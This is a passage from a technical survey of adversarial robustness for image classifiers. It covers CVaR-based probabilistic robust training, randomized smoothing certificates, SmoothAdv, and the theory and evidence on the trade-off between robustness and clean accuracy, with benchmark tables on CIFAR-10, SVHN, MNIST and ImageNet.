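where g is the gradient with respect to the input and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the entries of δ are independent with mean zero and variance s², the gradient term averages to zero. The last term averages to ½s² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Noise augmentation therefore penalizes curvature and barely affects the gradient, while an ℓ∞ adversary gains about ε‖g‖₁ from the gradient alone.

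Worst-case perturbations and random noise have very different effects in logistic regression. If a model has 3,072 equal weights, scaled so that the worst perturbation lowers the weighted sum by 1, uniform noise with the same limit raises the average loss by at most about 0.00001. Minimizing that average therefore hardly changes the weights.

Training deep networks on random perturbations makes them more robust to noise, but a search can still find perturbations that fool them on nearly every input. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on uniform noise had 94.2% accuracy on clean images, 0.3% under ten-step PGD and 0.05% under 20-step PGD.

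### Training on the worst few per cent

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey and colleagues want to minimize the ρ-essential supremum, the loss level that at most a fraction ρ of perturbations exceed. This quantile of the loss is hard to minimize from samples. At ρ = 1%, a batch of 20 random perturbations has an 82% chance of containing none of the worst 1%. The quantile is also neither smooth nor convex.

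They replace it with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, and one can compute it as

CVaR = min over α of { α + E[max(0, L − α)] / ρ }.

In the earlier three-region example, 9.9% of the perturbation set has loss 2 and 0.1% has loss 5. The worst 1% of the set contains the whole region with loss 5 and part of the region with loss 2, so CVaR at ρ = 1% is 2.3. If the loss in the rarest region rises from 5 to 10, CVaR rises to 2.8, while the essential supremum is 2 in both cases. CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the essential supremum.

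For a fixed model, the expression in braces is convex in α whatever the network looks like, so gradient descent can find the best α. Each update then works as follows:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each input and compute their losses.
2. Find the share of these losses that are at least α, and replace α by α − η(1 − share/ρ), where η is a step size. This raises α if the share is above ρ and lowers it if the share is below.
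3. Repeat items 1 and 2 until T rounds are complete.
4. Update θ with the gradient of the average of max(0, L − α)/ρ, which uses only the draws with losses above α.

Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and η = 1, and found little benefit from more than ten rounds. These settings work badly at small ρ. At ρ = 1%, if just one of the 20 losses is above α, the share above α is 5% and α jumps by 4, which is more than most losses.

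They report unstable training at small ρ. They also found, to their surprise, that models trained with larger ρ tended to withstand more of the random perturbations. They tried values up to 4, although ρ is supposed to be a fraction. With ρ above 1, the share can never reach ρ, so α keeps falling. Once α is below every loss, the last step weights all draws equally, and the method becomes noise augmentation with 20 draws per input and a smaller gradient.

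### Results on three datasets

Robey and colleagues tested their models with uniform noise and PGD, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. The "99% of noise" column gives the share of test images that a model classified correctly under at least 99 of 100 random perturbations:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Noise, average | 99% of noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
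| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CVaR | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.4% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | Noise | 94.7% | 94.4% | 89.9% | 2.1% |
| SVHN | PGD | 91.2% | 91.3% | 83.8% | 44.9% |
| SVHN | CVaR | 95.0% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3.1% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Noise | 99.4% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 5.2% |
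| MNIST | PGD | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | CVaR | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 26.0% |

CVaR training has the best result in the "99% of noise" column on all three datasets, and lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The noise baseline on CIFAR-10 looks suspiciously weak, because training on noise should improve accuracy under that same noise, yet it does no better than ordinary training. The test is also lenient. With only 100 draws, an image on which 3% of perturbations cause an error still passes about one time in five.

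Judging by their settings, Robey and colleagues' method doesn't take considerably less computation than adversarial training, although they say it does. Its twenty draws require up to 20 parameter gradients per image in the last step alone, while ten-step PGD training needs 11 gradients in total. For PRBench, Zhang and colleagues timed an epoch at 61 seconds with CVaR, 30 with PGD and 3 with plain noise.

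### The dispute over rare perturbations

The case for this criterion is that a few rare perturbations cause most of the cost of worst-case training. Robey and colleagues point to control theory, where engineers often design a system to withstand disturbances with high probability instead of always. They also prove a result for two classes of normally distributed data, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier under their criterion behaves as if the adversary could shift each class mean by only about

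ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. As d grows, this shift vanishes, and so does the loss of clean accuracy.

Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage of high dimensions, but the protection vanishes along with the loss of accuracy. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 1%, the classifier allows for a shift of only 0.042ε. Even when ρ is one in a billion, it allows for only 0.11ε, while an attacker can still use the full ε.

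Control engineers can ignore rare disturbances, such as unusual gusts of wind, because no attacker chooses them. In the CIFAR-10 results, PGD found errors on 99.3% of images for the CVaR model. At least 87.8% of all test images passed the 99% test but had errors that PGD found. Passing that test is therefore almost no evidence of resistance to a deliberate attacker.

As a second argument, Robey and colleagues construct problems in which worst-case learning needs more training examples than their criterion does, by a factor that grows as log₂(1/ρ). This factor is only about 10 at ρ = 0.001, although they call the saving exponential.

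### PGD and noise training on both measures

Zhang and colleagues conclude from PRBench that robustness to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that special training for it may have little practical use. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. The noise columns again show the share of images that withstand 99% of random perturbations, at a limit of 0.03. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the last column:

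| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack | Noise, correct images only | Noise, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 49.5% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 98.2% | 81.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 46.5% | 47.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

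AT-PR runs PGD from several starts and trains on the example surrounded by the largest region in which every perturbation causes an error. It takes 160 seconds per epoch.

The claim that PGD training gives noise robustness without training on noise depends on which images one counts. Zhang and colleagues exclude images that the model misclassifies before any perturbation, so their measure does not penalize PGD training for its lower clean accuracy. Over all test images, noise training scores about 7 points higher than PGD training. Zhang and colleagues argue that counting the misclassified images would reward a model for being consistently wrong. However, the formula of Robey and colleagues compares each prediction with the true label, so an image that stays misclassified counts as a failure.

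PGD training does better than training on uniform noise when the test noise is larger than the perturbations used in training. At a limit of 0.12, its accuracy on noisy copies, averaged over all images, is 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for uniform noise. But training on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6% in the same test, so training on noise can match PGD training if the noise has the right distribution.

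CVaR training does worse here than training with plain noise on both clean accuracy and the all-images measure, contrary to the results of Robey and colleagues. Its 33.5% accuracy under PGD is also misleading, because a margin attack reduces the model's accuracy to zero, which is the usual pattern of gradient masking.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhang and colleagues report that their weighted Langevin method improves noise robustness over PGD, TRADES, MART and AT-PR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The improvement grows with the size of the noise, but accuracy under PGD and margin attacks is somewhat lower than with unweighted adversarial training.

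### Randomized smoothing

Random perturbations can also guarantee robustness against every attack of limited size if they are part of the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers had used the same construction with weaker guarantees.

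Suppose that f returns label A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. An attacker replaces x by x + δ, which moves the centre of the noise by δ.
2. Among all functions f that return A with probability p around x, find the one that returns A least often around x + δ. It should return A where the move reduces the noise density most, which is on the side facing away from δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, this worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
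3. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary must therefore lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
4. This probability stays above one half, so g still returns A, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. In the worst case, an attack of length 0.5 lowers the probability of A to 0.91, one of length 1 lowers it to 0.63, and one of length 1.16 lowers it to 0.5. A perturbation of length 1.16 could change 100 pixel values by about 30 brightness levels each.

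Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible if one knows only the probabilities of the labels. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a neural network of any size. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

The guarantee requires noise far larger than the attacks it covers, because most effects of random noise cancel. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, about 24 times the certified radius at p = 0.99. Uniform noise with a limit of 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel value. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give a certified radius of 0.042 at p = 0.99, while an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. A model can therefore withstand 99% of random perturbations and still have almost no guaranteed protection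 against the worst perturbation within the same limit.

### How many samples a certificate takes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They first use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then count how often f returns it on 100,000 new copies. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 99.9%. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the radius formula; otherwise the procedure abstains. The chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false guarantee is therefore at most 0.1%.

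If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.145, slightly less than the 1.16 for p = 0.99. If all 100,000 get the same label, the radius is still only 3.8σ, because a sample of that size can miss rare errors. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Prediction alone, with 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force abstentions inside the certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie.

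### Training the base classifier

Noise augmentation does have an important use here. Smoothing works only if f recognizes very noisy images, and a network with ordinary training never sees any. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ that they use for certification. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Their best ImageNet results were:

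| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A larger σ can certify larger radii, but it hides more of the image and lowers clean accuracy.

### Running PGD against the smoothed classifier

Adversarial training can improve f further if the search attacks g instead of f. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, call this method SmoothAdv. Let F(x) be the probability that the network gives to the correct label. SmoothAdv uses PGD to look for the perturbed input x′, within an ℓ2 limit, that maximizes

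−log( average over noise of F(x′ + noise) ).

The attack has to average the correct label's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 on two noisy copies, and another gives it 0.3 on both. The first perturbation has the higher average loss, 3.45 against 1.20. But the second does more damage to the smoothed prediction, because it lowers the average probability to 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the first. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that average the losses and found them ineffective.

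Each training update works as follows:

1. Draw m Gaussian noise samples for an image, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Run PGD for two to ten steps, using the average of F over these m noisy copies to compute the gradient. An alternative attack, DDN, looks for the closest adversarial example.
3. Add the same m noise samples to the perturbed image and update θ on the results.

With m = 8 noise samples and ten attack steps, training computes 80 input gradients and 8 parameter gradients per image. Using more noise samples tended to give higher certified accuracy.

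The certificate itself doesn't change. It depends only on how the trained f votes on noisy copies, so it holds even if PGD missed the worst perturbation during training. A weak search can make the certified radii smaller, but it can't make them wrong. These are the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Noise training | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
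| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

The extra data are small ImageNet images, used for pre-training, and 500,000 originally unlabelled images with machine-made labels. They help mainly at small radii. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. Salman and colleagues report the best of a large grid of models at each radius, which favours SmoothAdv slightly, but the gains on CIFAR-10 are too large for selection to explain.

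Part of the gain comes from searching on noisy images. The ImageNet models used m = 1, so the average had only one term and putting the logarithm inside or outside it made no difference. In a separate comparison, also with m = 1, SmoothAdv was more robust overall than training on ordinary PGD examples of the base classifier, whether or not noise was added to them afterwards.

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ attacks, but inefficiently. To cover every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 radius must be 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at that radius. To cover perturbations up to 8/255, the radius must be 1.74, and their best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 was 25%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255, but that accuracy is not certified.

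### Certified accuracy in recent work

Recent methods improve the base classifier by removing the noise before classification. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues introduced diffusion-denoised smoothing, which passes the noisy image through a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) and then through an ordinary classifier. The guarantee holds for any base function, so it still applies to the two networks run in sequence.

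Large noise lowers accuracy even with denoising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. With a version of its denoising method, clean accuracy was 70%, 60% and 48% at three noise levels.

SmoothAdv no longer leads among smoothing methods on MNIST. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares certified accuracy at radius 0.75 with noise level σ = 0.25. Smoothing with noise training alone reached 69.0%, SmoothAdv 79.6%, and diffusion-denoised smoothing with pre-trained networks 90.2%. SmoothMix, another training method for smoothed classifiers, reached 96.9%. These figures don't apply to photographs, because MNIST digits are easy to recognize under noise.

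*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead chooses the noise level separately for each input, from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. It reports that this takes only modest extra computation and gives strong results at both small and large radii, which a single σ can't do. The proof of Cohen and colleagues assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, so when σ varies, a valid certificate must also rule out attacks that change the chosen noise level. With the 10,000 samples per certificate used in the experiments, ordinary smoothing could certify a radius of at most 3.2σ.

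## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Robust training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unchanged inputs. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training, which raised the number of errors on the 10,000 clean test images from about 480 to about 1,270. PGD training also raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 from 3.5% to 45.8%.

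How much clean accuracy falls depends on the task and the perturbation set. On MNIST, PGD training at ε = 0.3 lowered it only from 99.2% to 98.8%. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) found no drop for rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 images. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

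Researchers disagree about why making a classifier robust to ℓ∞ attacks lowers its standard accuracy. If the data distribution causes the drop, even the best possible classifier must lose some accuracy to become robust. If the drop comes from having too few examples or from the training method, better training could remove it.

### A problem where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of features:

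- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Their example uses p = 0.95.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

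An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Each then has mean −0.03y, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change barely affects x₁, which is always close to 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has clean error δ, its robust accuracy is at most

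δ · p/(1 − p),

as long as ε is at least 2η. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

This is because the attack changes how often the two kinds of feature disagree. In clean data, x₁ and the weak features point to different labels 5% of the time, and the weak features are then right. After the attack, they disagree 95% of the time, and x₁ is right. The inputs in these two cases look the same, so a classifier has to treat them the same way. If it follows x₁ on a share s of them, it makes clean errors on at least 0.05s of all inputs and gains 0.95s in robust accuracy. Each point of clean error therefore raises robust accuracy by at most 19 points. On the remaining inputs, where both kinds of feature agree, the gain per point of clean error is smaller.

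This bound applies to every classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of the distribution, so more data wouldn't help. The training loss can still determine which end of the trade-off a classifier reaches. For a linear classifier in this problem, Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimizing ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while minimizing worst-case loss gives 95% for both.

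They also looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that photographs work like this. Because researchers choose ε so that people can't see the change, a person is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. The human example shows that high robust accuracy is possible, but not whether the last few points of clean accuracy depend on features an adversary can flip.

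### Natural error and boundary error

TRADES turns the trade-off into a setting that the trainer can adjust. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. For the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD gives these estimates:

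| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| PGD | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

PGD training removed about 50 points of boundary error and added 8 points of natural error. The boundary figures are lower bounds.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the model's output at x. The first term compares f(x) with the correct label, and the second compares f(x) with the output at a perturbed input. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. The original paper writes β as 1/λ.

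In the two-class case, f(x) is a single score whose sign gives the prediction. A perturbation that changes the prediction makes f(x)·f(x + δ) zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues apply a loss function to this product that is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or negative, so the average loss is at least the boundary error. Lowering the second term therefore lowers an upper bound on the boundary error.

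The search for δ works as in PGD, except that it can't start exactly at x. The two outputs are identical there, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. TRADES therefore starts from x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001.

Raising β moves the model along the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and tested it with 20-step PGD:

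| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 4 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and reduces clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduces clean accuracy by only 0.25.

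Zhang and colleagues take these results as support for their theory, but the decomposition holds for any classifier by definition and doesn't imply that lowering one error must raise the other. The table shows a trade-off for one network trained with one method on 50,000 images. A different network or a larger dataset could do better on both measures.

### When the correct label changes within the perturbation set

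Sometimes the definition of robustness itself creates the conflict. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose correct label switches every ε. Any input can then reach a region with the other label by moving at most ε. They compare two classifiers:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct label | 0% | 100% | 100% |
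| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The constant classifier has the lowest possible robust error, although it ignores its input. The perfect classifier makes a robust error on every input because it changes its answer exactly when the correct label changes. The worst-case loss counts this change as an error because it uses the label of the original x for every point in the perturbation set.

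Changing the objective can remove this conflict. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) compares the model's output at x + δ with the true label probabilities at x + δ rather than at x. A model that gives the true probabilities everywhere then has zero error under both ordinary and robust measures. Those probabilities are unknown for photographs, so training can only approximate the objective.

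How much this trade-off matters for images depends on how often an allowed perturbation changes what an image shows. That seems rare for clear photographs at ε = 8/255, but a slight change may make a small, blurred image of a cat look as much like a dog as a cat.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, their perturbation sets don't overlap, and a classifier can in principle give the right label throughout each set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances:

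| Dataset | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues left out three SVHN training images, including one that appears twice with different labels. They left out a handful of images for similar reasons from Restricted ImageNet, which contains a selection of ImageNet classes.

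If the classes are separated, there is provably a classifier that is both robust and perfectly accurate. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the set of all possible images of each class and picks the nearest class. If the classes are 0.212 apart and the adversary can move an image by 0.031, the perturbed image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the prediction stays correct. Each class's score also changes only in proportion to how far the input moves.

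Constructing this classifier requires knowing every image that each class could contain, which no training set provides. Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary network architectures with access to the test images, and reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore represent a robust classifier for those images, but this result doesn't show that training can find one from the training set alone.

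Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They note that the example of Tsipras and colleagues violates their separation condition, because x₁ sometimes has the wrong sign and the normal distributions of the weak features overlap. But their measurements can't rule out such a distribution, because a finite sample can look well separated even when the trade-off is unavoidable. If one drew 50,000 examples from the 10,000-feature problem above, the closest pair with different labels would be about 4 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, because random noise alone makes at least one feature differ by that much. The adversary needs only ε = 0.06.

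Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap when they say that the measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. Their theorem concerns the best possible classifier for separated classes. Applying it to photographs requires assuming that the full classes are as well separated as the samples.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* that the trade-off is inherent. They derive an inequality, similar to the uncertainty principle in physics, that sets a lower limit on the product of how widely inputs near the decision boundary spread and how sensitive the loss is there. They conclude that a model can't be both arbitrarily accurate near the boundary and insensitive to small perturbations. But their formal definition weights inputs by their loss over the whole input space. When the classes are separated, the high-loss inputs can lie in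 the gaps between them, where there are no real images for a steep loss to affect. The inequality alone therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that is accurate and robust on the data.

### Robust learning can need more examples

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from the available data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes with normally distributed inputs. Class 1 has mean θ*, a list of d numbers with typical size 1, and class −1 has mean −θ*. The random noise in each feature has a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4).

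The simplest way to learn is to average the training examples after reversing the sign of those from class −1. The average, w, gives the weights of a linear classifier. With one training example, w is mostly noise, but the many small correct contributions still add up to a large score with the right sign. The noise makes attacks more effective because an ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, and noise increases ‖w‖₁. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n.

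One can calculate the effect for d = 3,072 features, with means of 1 or −1, noise of 3.7 and ε = 0.5:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 87% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In general, a single example is enough for high clean accuracy in this model, but robust accuracy needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

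They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust training of standard networks. In their experiment, robust accuracy was 47% on test images and about 50 points higher on training images. MNIST may be easier because its pixels are almost all black or white. They analyse a second model with two-valued features, in which rounding each perturbed feature back to the nearest allowed value removes the need for more data. Similar rounding also greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST.

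These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. In the normal model, the classifier has excellent clean accuracy with any number of examples.

### How correct extra examples can lower clean accuracy

Raghunathan and colleagues explain the fall in clean accuracy without assuming that accuracy and robustness conflict. They study linear regression in which the true function has zero clean error and zero robust error. Of the weights that fit every example exactly, training chooses those with the smallest ℓ2 norm. They show that adding correctly labelled examples can still increase the clean error.

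Suppose there are three features and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), so ordinary training learns (0, 0, 1), which gets only the first weight wrong. If we add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest solution makes each 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second weight wrong.

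The effect on test error depends on how much each feature varies. If the variances of the first two features are 1 and 10, the extra example raises the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. If both variances were 1, the error would fall from 1 to 0.5. The error rises in the first case because the preference for small weights spreads the example's effect onto the second feature, which varies more in the test data.

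Training on perturbed inputs can also increase error when fitting a curve. Raghunathan and colleagues use a true function shaped like a staircase and training inputs that mostly lie on the steps. Ordinary training fits a straight line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. Adding perturbed copies of the inputs forces the curve to be flat around each training point. The smoothest curve that does this bends away from the staircase where there are few examples and has a larger error overall.

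In both examples the problem disappears with enough data, because the training points eventually determine the whole function. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes this for the staircase, where the gap in clean error shrinks as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues also observed a shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 and inferred that it might vanish with unlimited data.

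Results from Tsipras and colleagues seem to contradict this. With small training sets, adversarial training under the ℓ2 norm improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and it reduced clean accuracy only as the training set grew. The two observations may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for a weak adversary, the gap can first grow and then shrink to zero as the training data increases. For a strong adversary, who can change the correct output, Min and colleagues found that the trade-off remains even with unlimited data. Experiments on CIFAR-10 stop at 50,000 labelled images, so they can't show whether the gap would close with more data.

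### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With few examples, adversarial training can even reduce the robustness it is meant to improve. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang prove this for a high-dimensional linear problem in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2023). The labels in their problem contain no noise, and adversarial training helps once there is enough data.

A small calculation shows how the trade-off can arise. Suppose one feature is 4 in class 1 and −4 in class −1, and 1,000 other features are pure noise with standard deviation 1. The adversary can move only the first feature, by at most 2. Training uses 50 examples and picks the linear classifier with the largest margin, which is the one whose decision boundary is farthest from the nearest training example.

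With so many noise features, the classifier can increase its margin by memorizing the noise in each example. How much it does so depends on how useful the first feature looks. In ordinary training this feature has size 4. In adversarial training the attack reduces it to 2, so the classifier gives it about half as much weight relative to the noise. The approximate accuracies on new examples are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
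|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | over 99.9% | 96% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 81% |

Adversarial training weakens the only useful feature, and the classifier compensates by fitting noise that doesn't help on new examples. Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on image datasets for visible attacks that remove information about the object, such as covering part of it. Against the usual small ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, however, PGD training raises robust accuracy by more than 40 points.

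### More data

If limited data cause much of the cost, extra images should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with robust self-training, which works in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new network on both sets, combining the ordinary loss with a worst-case loss.

The ordinary classifier is accurate on unchanged images, so its labels keep the new network accurate on them too. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise, training on these labels removes the trade-off. Given unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

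On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images and tested with a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The gap in clean accuracy between PGD training and ordinary training on the same images fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. The machine-made labels seem to be essential. A method that used the same extra images only to make predictions stable, without the ordinary loss on them, reached 56.5% robust accuracy but just 83.2% clean accuracy.

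The extra images can also be artificial. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on tens of millions of images from a diffusion model. Their best network had 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 images, so the gain suggests that ordinary adversarial training leaves much of the information in those images unused.

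### Changes to the network and the training

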